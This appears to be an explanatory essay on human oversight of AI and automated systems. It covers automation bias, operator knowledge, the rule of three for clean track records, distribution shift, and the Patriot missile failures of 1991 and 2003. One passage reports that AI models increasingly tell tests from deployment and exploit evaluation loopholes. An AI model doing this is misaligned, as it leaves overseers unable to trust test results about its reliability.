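# Human operators' understanding of AI systems and the limits of a track record in new situations

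## What operators know about an AI system and what its track record can show

People supervise many AI systems. A radiologist reads a scan beside software that highlights suspect areas, an air-defence crew watches a computer distinguish aircraft from missiles, and a programmer approves or stops the steps that a language model proposes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires humans to oversee high-risk AI systems to address the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, report that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that it fails easily, because overseers miss wrong outputs and a badly designed role can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

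An operator is a person who supervises an AI or other automated system, or who decides whether to follow its advice. Much of that advice comes from decision support systems, software that recommends, ranks or warns and leaves the decision to a person. An AI agent leaves less to the person, since it carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. With either kind of system, the operator must decide how far to trust it, usually based on what she knows about it and on its track record, meaning its observed results on past cases.

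In an invented case, an inspector at a container port works with a program that reads X-ray images of containers and marks each one "clear" or "open". Over the past year the port opened 1,000 containers regardless of the mark, and the mark was right every time. This morning a refrigerated container of a make new to the port arrives, and the program marks it "clear". Lorries are queuing behind it. The inspector can let it pass because of the program's record, or open it because of a doubt she may find hard to put into words.

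If she lets it pass and it holds contraband, she has made a commission error, which means acting on a system's wrong advice. If the program had worked only as an alarm and stayed quiet, the same mistake would be an omission error, which means failing to act because the system gave no warning. Both errors are typical of automation bias, which is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites the British Post Office, where faith in a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who trusted the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was faulty.

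People also make the opposite mistake. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice even though the evidence favours following it. An inspector who opened every container for a month after one false alarm would be showing it, and would cause delays at the port. She should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the kind of case at hand. The main difficulty is knowing how reliable it is on that kind of case, because her figure is for containers in general and she needs one for refrigerated containers of a new make.

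### Three kinds of knowledge

The inspector may have three kinds of knowledge. Subject expertise is skill in the task itself, such as reading an X-ray image and spotting a wall that is a few inches too thick. AI knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems in general work and fail. For example, she may know that image-recognition software learns from examples and can misread images unlike them without any outward sign of trouble. System familiarity is experience with, and knowledge of, the particular system in use. She may have noticed that this program tends to pass dense cargo, or have heard that its makers changed it in the spring.

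A person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A customs officer with thirty years' experience may know nothing about machine learning, and the engineer who built the program may never have seen a smuggler's false wall. The three kinds also help in different ways. An operator with subject expertise can solve a case herself and compare her answer with the program's. This works on unfamiliar cases too, as long as she has time and people can do the task. AI knowledge can give her a reason to check some containers more closely than others, but it can't tell her what is inside them. System familiarity tells her where this program errs, but if it comes from experience alone, it covers only the errors she has seen. Evidence about the value of one kind of knowledge therefore does not apply to the other two.

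Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly, suggesting that developers might check a system's technical functions against benchmarks while experts in the field use their knowledge of the context to judge individual outputs. Their example is a tool that scores head scans for bleeding. A radiologist reviews the flags, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift. They add that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it.

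System familiarity is the most likely of the three to mislead, because operators can mistake uneventful use for knowledge of the system. Kahn and colleagues point to behavioural research in which people with only a little familiarity with a technology became overconfident about it. Their main example is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that leaves the driver responsible. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tested it himself and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, the first fatal crash in the United States involving Autopilot occurred when the system failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. One email proves little about drivers in general, but McNeill presumably had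 better access to technical information about the car than any customer, and some smooth journeys were still enough to relax his attention. Kahn and colleagues also mention a study in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system carried their level of trust over to other, potentially weaker ones.

### How automation erodes an operator's skill

Operators can also lose knowledge by working with automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and want to remove them. These designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little planned support. One of those tasks is taking over when conditions become abnormal.

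Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skills fade without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, in very few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. When the operator then has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, and the task requires more skill than usual. Diagnosis also suffers, because people retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that their operators had gained under manual control and that later generations would not have.

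An operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have time for this and has to make decisions with minimal information.

Monitoring, the other task left to people, is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not look closely at a machine that has run acceptably for a long time. Her strongest objection is that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing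 the job well, which she called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see by what standard the operator could judge them.

That last claim is too strong for some modern decision support, because checking can be much easier than deciding. Once software has pointed to a shadow on a scan, for example, a radiologist can look at the shadow. The claim holds better for outputs that nobody can inspect in that way, such as a predicted risk of illness next week. Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own, but the argument has lasted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the charge of irony from automation to training, procedures and design, on the ground that all of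 them treat human variability as a liability although few of them would work without it.

A program that errs once in a thousand containers gives the inspector almost no experience of its errors. Her system familiarity comes almost entirely from seeing it succeed. This is why Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge also recognized that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

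### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the inspector sets her own impressions aside and relies on the numbers alone. The program made no errors in 1,000 containers. That does not put its error rate at zero, and statisticians have a simple formula, the rule of three, for how high the rate could still be. It needs only school algebra. Call the true error rate p. The chance of a right answer on one case is 1 − p, and the chance of n right answers in a row, if the cases are independent, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Now find the error rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

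(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With no errors in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 containers. A program with an error rate above 0.3% would process 1,000 containers without an error less than once in twenty tries.

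The approximation is good even for short records. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that for 20 cases it gives 15%, where the exact figure is 14%. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and they wanted surgeons to stop reading a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. They applied the formula to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury ending in death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the clean record was compatible with a rate of 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare an operation the method of choice on the basis of a single such study.

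The inspector's 0.3% bound depends on several assumptions. One is that the cases are independent. If her 1,000 containers came from 50 shippers, each of whom packs every container alike, the record is closer to 50 cases than to 1,000, and the bound rises towards 6%. Another is that staff would have noticed any errors. Her port opened every container in the sample, but if it had opened only those marked "open", staff would not have learned what they had let through. If checks reveal half of all errors, a clean record of 1,000 containers supports a bound of 0.6%.

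Interpreting an AI agent's track record requires deciding whether a case is a single step or a whole run. A record of 1,000 steps without an error is consistent with an error rate of 0.3% per step. If steps are independent, about 26% of 100-step runs would contain at least one error at that rate.

### When future cases differ from past ones

The assumption that causes operators the most trouble is that future cases will resemble past ones, with the same kinds of cases in the same proportions and with the same right answers. When the cases a system receives differ from those used to build or test it, the difference is called distribution shift. How useful the track record remains depends on what has changed.

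Sometimes a new situation changes only the mix of easy and hard cases, and that alone can raise a program's overall error rate. Another program at the port might err on 1% of easy images and 20% of hard ones. If 90% of the containers are easy, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If a new shipping route brings in more hard cargo, so that easy and hard containers arrive in equal numbers, the rate becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. The program errs more than three times as often, although its performance on each kind of container is the same. An operator who knows the two rates and the expected mix can calculate this in advance. Each additional ten percentage points of hard cases adds 1.9 points to the overall error rate.

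The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the error rate for hard cases is known, and records often contain few hard cases. In a record of 1,000 containers with a 90/10 mix, the 20% comes from 20 errors in 100 hard cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%. Under the even mix, the overall error rate could then be about 7% to 15%. Records with no errors have the same weakness. A review of drug-safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. If 50 of the inspector's 1,000 containers had carried frozen goods, she could claim only that the error rate for frozen goods was below about 6%, whatever the bound for the whole record.

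A change in the mix of cases can also alter what a flag means. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes a pneumonia classifier that was trained when the disease was rare but has to work when it is common. In an invented example, such a classifier catches 90% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. About 15% of its flags are correct when 1% of patients have pneumonia, and about 82% are correct when 20% do. Its overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6%. But a doctor who learned while the disease was rare that most flags are false would now be mistaken, because most are correct.

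A harder situation arises when a novel case turns up, a case of a kind absent, or almost absent, from the track record. Let q be the share of future cases that belong to the new kind, e the error rate on the old kinds and u the error rate on the new one. Then

future error rate = (1 − q) × e + q × u

and the record contains no information about u. If 5% of future containers are refrigerated and e is 0.3%, the overall rate could be about 0.3%, should the program handle all of them correctly, or about 5.3%, should it fail on every one. A port manager who thinks in averages may find that range tolerable. The inspector has one refrigerated container in front of her, for which q is in effect 1, and on the statistics alone her thousand successes set no bound at all.

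If a kind of case occurs once in 1,000 on average, an AI system's track record of 1,000 independent cases has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not including it.

| Clean cases in the record | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a one-in-1,000 kind is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

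Any one of these kinds may not matter much, but there can be many of them. If a hundred different oddities each occur once in 1,000 containers, a record of 1,000 containers will miss 37 of them on average. The operator would then meet something absent from the record in about one of every 27 future containers (3.7%).

The third possibility is that the relation between inputs and right answers changes while the inputs look the same as before. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, collects examples from hospitals. Newer tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, pick up smaller amounts, so a "detectable" level no longer means what it meant when developers trained the older prediction models. Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, made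 models that predict heart disease less accurate, because the same patient now ran a different risk. Suppose that a system answers yes-or-no questions with 1% error, and that the right answer then flips for a random tenth of the cases. The error rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8%, with no sign of the change in the inputs.

An update to the system also limits what its track record can show, because the version that produced the record is gone, even though the cases and right answers stay the same. The operator may not be able to see the change. According to Finlayson and colleagues, even a routine update of a hospital's electronic records can alter the internal definition of a variable, which changes the meaning of the numbers a prediction model receives. Car makers send new driver-assistance software over the air, and Kahn and colleagues observe that drivers get written notes with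 it but take no test. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles over one such feature and delivered the remedy, extra alerts and controls, over the air. An update usually aims at improvement, and much of the old behaviour may survive it, but the old version's cases don't count towards the new version's own record. After 50 cases without an error, that record supports an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate, however long the old version ran.

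A developer's tests of a language model before release are also a track record, and often the only one on the first day of use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Where that happens, a test and a real task are different kinds of case even if their wording is identical, so good test results are weaker evidence about real tasks than the rule of three would suggest.

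Specialists have names for these changes but do not all classify them the same way. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), "covariate shift" means that the inputs change while their relation to the outcome stays stable, as when a model that learned from younger patients receives older ones. "Concept shift" means that the relation changes while the inputs stay stable, for example after doctors revise a treatment protocol. "Label shift" refers to a change in how common each answer is, as in the pneumonia example, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also illustrates it with the arrival of an entirely new class. Covariate shift, too, covers both a new mix of familiar cases, whose effect an operator can calculate, and cases nobody has seen before, whose effect she cannot.

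*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes two models that had similarly poor accuracy but needed different fixes. Both used American census data to predict whether a person has a job. One learned from data with too many people aged 25 or under and reached 69% accuracy on the general population. The other learned only from people aged 25 or under and reached 66%. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised the first model's accuracy to 80%. The second model's data had no older people to reweight, so it needed data on all ages to reach 73%.

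Their third experiment tested a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicted. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so two people who looked identical to the model had different chances of being employed if they lived in different states. When the researchers added education as an input, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

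To find out which change is to blame for a given drop, the researchers split the rise in error into three parts. Write R(old) and R(new) for the error rates on each type of case before and after the change, and average them over the old mix of cases, the new mix, and a "shared" mix of cases common in both:

rise in error = [shared mix, R(old) − old mix, R(old)] + [shared mix, R(new) − shared mix, R(old)] + [new mix, R(new) − shared mix, R(new)]

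The first bracket grows when hard but familiar cases become more frequent, the middle one when the relation between inputs and answers changes, and the last when the system does badly on cases that were rare or absent before. Cai and colleagues concede that the border between the first and last brackets, which both concern the mix of cases, is partly arbitrary. A bigger obstacle for an operator is that the method needs cases from the new setting whose right answers are already known, so it explains a drop after it has happened. Reducing one part of the drop can also increase another. On satellite images, a technique designed to make the model represent old and new pictures similarly reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation, and the model did no better overall.

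### When a record still counts

A track record is evidence about a new case when that case shares the causes of past success. Operators can't require exact repetition, because no two containers are identical and they would then learn nothing from any record. Suppose the port's program compares the density of the cargo with the declared contents, and a cooling unit does not disturb the comparison. Then the thousand successes are good evidence about how the program will handle the refrigerated container. If the program instead looks for departures from the outline of an ordinary steel box, they are very little evidence. The number of successes is the same in both cases, so operators need other information to tell whether the record applies to the new container.

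Statisticians can include such outside knowledge in the calculation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, criticise the rule of three for leaving it out. In their example from medical imaging, an older contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000, and 167 patients have received a new agent without any reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that this risk is probably about the same as the older agent's, and 95% likely to be less than five times as high. That belief counts for about as much as data from 28 earlier patients. Updating it with the 167 results lowers the 95% limit to 0.11%, a sixteenth of what the rule gives.

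Nearly all of that gain comes from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old. Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of this assumption widely and the limit never rose above 0.4%, but they always set the expected risk equal to the old agent's. If there had been a chemical reason to expect a higher risk, the same record of 167 patients would have been much less reassuring. Prior knowledge allows a stronger conclusion from a short record, but any error in that knowledge carries over into the conclusion.

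They also show that a pessimistic estimate is not always the safe one. Smith, one of the three, had a daughter who was the first newborn to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the upper bound from the rule of three is used as the false alarm rate, the baby's chance of having the disorder is just under 2%. An estimate that draws on what experts knew about the test gives 5.3%. If the rate is set at zero because the record contains no false alarms, she is certain to have the disorder. Assuming the worst about the test therefore makes the danger to the child look smaller. An operator who overestimates how often a warning system gives false alarms makes the same mistake when she dismisses a true one.

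To judge whether a new case shares the causes of past success, an operator has to know what the system responds to, whether the new case differs in that respect, and whether the right answer still depends on the same things as before. Subject expertise covers the last of these and part of the second. It cannot cover what the system responds to, because software may reach right answers by a method no expert would use. Finlayson and colleagues mention a program for predicting hip fractures that turned out to depend on the model of the X-ray scanner and on the technician. A radiologist would see nothing unusual in a hip X-ray from a new scanner, but it might have been a new kind of case for that program.

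An operator also cannot safely predict where an AI system will fail from what people find difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because in early 2026 some could answer expert-level mathematics questions but still made mistakes counting the objects in a picture. AI knowledge prepares an operator for this in general, but not for the particular weaknesses of her own system. For that she needs system familiarity that a run of successes does not provide, such as knowing which images the developers used and which parts of an image affect the result. Software that flags unusual inputs can supply some of it. At the port, the maker of the program knows whether its training images included any refrigerated containers, and the inspector knows that a cooling unit fills one end of the picture and could hide something. Unless one of them tells the other,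 neither can judge how far to rely on the thousand clean results this morning.

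## Patriot missile crews in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a mobile ground-based system that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles. In two wars against Iraq, its crews failed in ways that people elsewhere in the Army had grounds to expect. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. This was an omission error, because the system gave the crew no target to engage. In 2003, Patriot batteries made two commission errors when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

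### What the computer does and what it leaves to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion usually has six batteries. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the computer finds and tracks targets. The radar scans the sky, and the computer picks out objects that move like the kind of target the crew has set it to find. It then predicts where each object should be when the radar next scans and checks only a small region around that point, called the "range gate". If the object appears there, the computer treats it as confirmed and tracks it for an intercept.

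Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In either mode, operators are supposed to add information the radar cannot supply, such as which friendly aircraft are due to pass, and they can abort a missile in flight. But in automatic mode they have few chances to influence the decision before launch.

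A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and a track is easier to misread. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But crews needed that mode against ballistic missiles, because intercepting one involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each. In the 1991 war, crews switched to automatic and fired at Iraqi Scuds.

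### An error of one part in a million

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to turn that count into seconds, which means multiplying by 0.1. Binary notation has no exact finite form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the computer in effect used 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost

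0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so the loss grew to 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds. The range gate was misplaced by the lost time multiplied by the missile's speed. The General Accounting Office calculated the first three columns below. The last column extrapolates from a measurement in Israel, where the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

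| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The target should be in the middle of the gate, so a shift of 50% of the gate's width, reached after about 20 hours, puts it on the edge. With any larger shift, the system loses the target. The distances assume that a Scud flies at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that the General Accounting Office gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still about twice the width of the gate.

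Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, nearly all of the error disappears in the subtraction. For pulses one second apart, about a millionth of a second would remain, in which a Scud travels some two millimetres. He found the answer in a wartime change to the software. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, needed in about half a dozen places, but had not inserted it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an old-style time from a new-style one:

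calculated interval = t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2⁻²⁰

The last term grows with the time since the computer was last started, reaching 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. If Skeel is right, an incomplete improvement made a harmless inaccuracy dangerous, and no amount of successful operation before the change could have revealed the danger.

### Who knew about the clock

The Army had bought the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. Batteries were supposed to operate for only a few hours in one place, then move to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia they stayed in place to guard ports and airfields against Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. The Army studied the Scuds closely and changed the software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, but it paid less attention to how long the computers stayed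 on. By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours, about five times as long as the system could run before losing its targets.

The first evidence of the drift came from Israel. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders did not attach external ones because they feared that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. Officials there confirmed the loss of accuracy but assumed that other users did not run their systems continuously for eight hours or more. They released a correction on 16 February. The Israeli data showed a 20% drift after 8 hours. At that rate, the drift would reach 50% after 20 hours and the system would fail, but the officials did not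 make this calculation.

On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit the barracks. Until then, a crew could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on internal Army documents, differs on two points. It reports that the technicians sent operators no alert, and that the new software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but not in Alpha Battery's computer. In both accounts, nobody had told the crew how many hours the system could safely run. The newspaper also quotes a Patriot office report saying the correction had seemed unimportant "because no prior related tracking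 problems had been seen". But crews usually shut their computers off briefly after several hours, so their past runs were unlikely to have shown a fault that disables the system after 20 hours. Alpha Battery was familiar with Scuds by then, but its computer had been running for so long that this one presented a new situation.

An alert officer could do little once the missile was on its way. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At 3,750 miles per hour, a missile covers 20 miles in about 19 seconds, less than a third of the time needed for a restart. He could read a radar screen well enough to see that something was wrong, but that skill was no help in fixing it. The crew needed to know about the system's 20-hour limit a day or more before the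 attack.

Army investigators called the clock error the most likely cause of the failure but said they would never know for certain. The General Accounting Office later checked the programs and calculations itself and agreed with the investigators. Skeel adds that critics seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. If they couldn't, a correctly placed range gate might not have saved the barracks.

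### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. It sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew then fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence, and killed both men in the Tornado.

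The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traces the classification to criteria that engineers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The criteria were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The missing reply was itself one of the criteria for the classification, so it gave the crew no independent reason to believe the symbol, though it looked like a second piece of evidence against the aircraft.

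People outside the battery might have provided such a check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and it lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry judged that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also found that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

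American investigators put more weight on the fault in the Tornado's IFF than the British did. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they attributed the misidentification to that fault and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British list of contributory factors also includes the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training and the routes planners had chosen for returning aircraft.

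Two days later the pilot of an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, and by luck hurt nobody. To prevent another mistaken launch, commanders also put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later blamed on radar interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but a ready launcher and a target are enough for a battery in automatic mode to fire, and the first available launcher did. There was no missile at the predicted point, so the interceptor followed its own seeker to a nearby F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

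UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. Accounts of the soldiers' conduct conflict. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports an official finding that they had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. Hawley maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley considers unfair and based on hindsight.

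### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the numbers of friendly flights and enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and the Patriots engaged the nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, so there were more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documents 23 Iraqi launches, which would still mean about 1,800 sorties for each missile.

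The board judged eight of the nine missile intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful, a nearly perfect record. The Patriot's error rate with friendly aircraft depends on the denominator. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of 0.005%, but two in the 11 times that batteries fired is 18%. A crew deciding whether to trust a missile symbol needs a figure closer to the 18%, because it acts only once the symbol has appeared. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of their engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. The board thought a largely automatic system whose operators trusted its software would suit such a heavy attack but was a poor match for the 2003 war.

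Ordinary trials were unlikely to expose such a rare event. At a rate of one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights has a 95% chance of producing no shootdowns. Lesser failures were much easier to see. The board noted that the encrypted form of IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had secured a lasting fix.

### Training and software acquisition

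Hawley blames how the Army prepared its crews. He writes that the Army was proud of the Patriot after the 1991 war and grew complacent about its automatic mode. Reports of close calls with friendly aircraft did little to harm the system's reputation, because no crew had shot one down. The Army then assigned less experienced crews and trained them less. Courses emphasised "rote drills", which rewarded trainees for following a fixed procedure correctly and gave them little practice in judging whether the computer was right. In Hawley's view, neither these operators nor the software could cope with an unusual case. An automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

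The successes of 1991 were poor grounds for that trust even if they were real. Hitting Scuds shows that a system can find and reach a missile, but it shows much less about how often the system will mistake a friendly aircraft for one. The successes were also disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument between the Army and two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over how well the Patriot had performed.

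Hawley has a stake in this account because he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper, to no effect, but others support his main point. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that their training covered generic threats but didn't teach them to identify false alarms.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much, so crews have to work with obvious faults. Ding traces the Patriot's problems back at least to 1985, when its main contractor, Raytheon, won a contract to modernise the software. He cites evidence that operational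 tests had shown the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected this nor told trainees about it. He argues that more experienced operators would have made little difference, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

The two accounts overlap, and Ding relies on Hawley as a witness. Hawley also criticises the waterfall model and wants developers to test designs with real operators while the designs can still be changed. The accounts differ most on whether a better crew could have saved the aircraft. For the Tornado, the British finding about delay counts against Ding, because waiting would probably have saved the aircraft and required no extra information. But a crew that believes a missile is a minute away needs a good reason to wait. The test results would have provided one, and both explanations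 cover the failure to include them in training. As at Dhahran, some specialists had the relevant knowledge of the system and did not pass it on.

The F/A-18 case only partly fits Ding's account. A system that can fire when told to "get ready" has a badly designed control, and operators might have pointed this out if they had tried it early. But Ding concedes that developers would have found it hard to foresee the false track, which he says arose when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. Neither training nor acquisition explains why the Tornado battery's communications equipment was still in transit.

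The Dhahran failure supports Ding's argument less clearly than he suggests. He attributes it to a gap between contractors and users, and developers who had spent a few days with a battery in the desert would surely have learned how long the computers stayed on. But the project office was revising the software every few weeks at the time, partly in response to field reports, rather than following a slow waterfall process. On Skeel's account, one of those revisions created the dangerous error.

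Ding offers little evidence that a more flexible approach helps. Three of his four cases are accidents, including the USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988. The fourth is an Air Force planning tool that engineers repaired within 12 hours during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, and he acknowledges that this was a single mission. He includes no cases of waterfall software that worked safely, so his comparison cannot show how much waterfall development adds to the risk.

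### Changes after the accidents

After Dhahran, the project office ran an endurance test to check that running the system for long periods caused no other problems. In 2003, after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took the more drastic step of barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the order nearly took the Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

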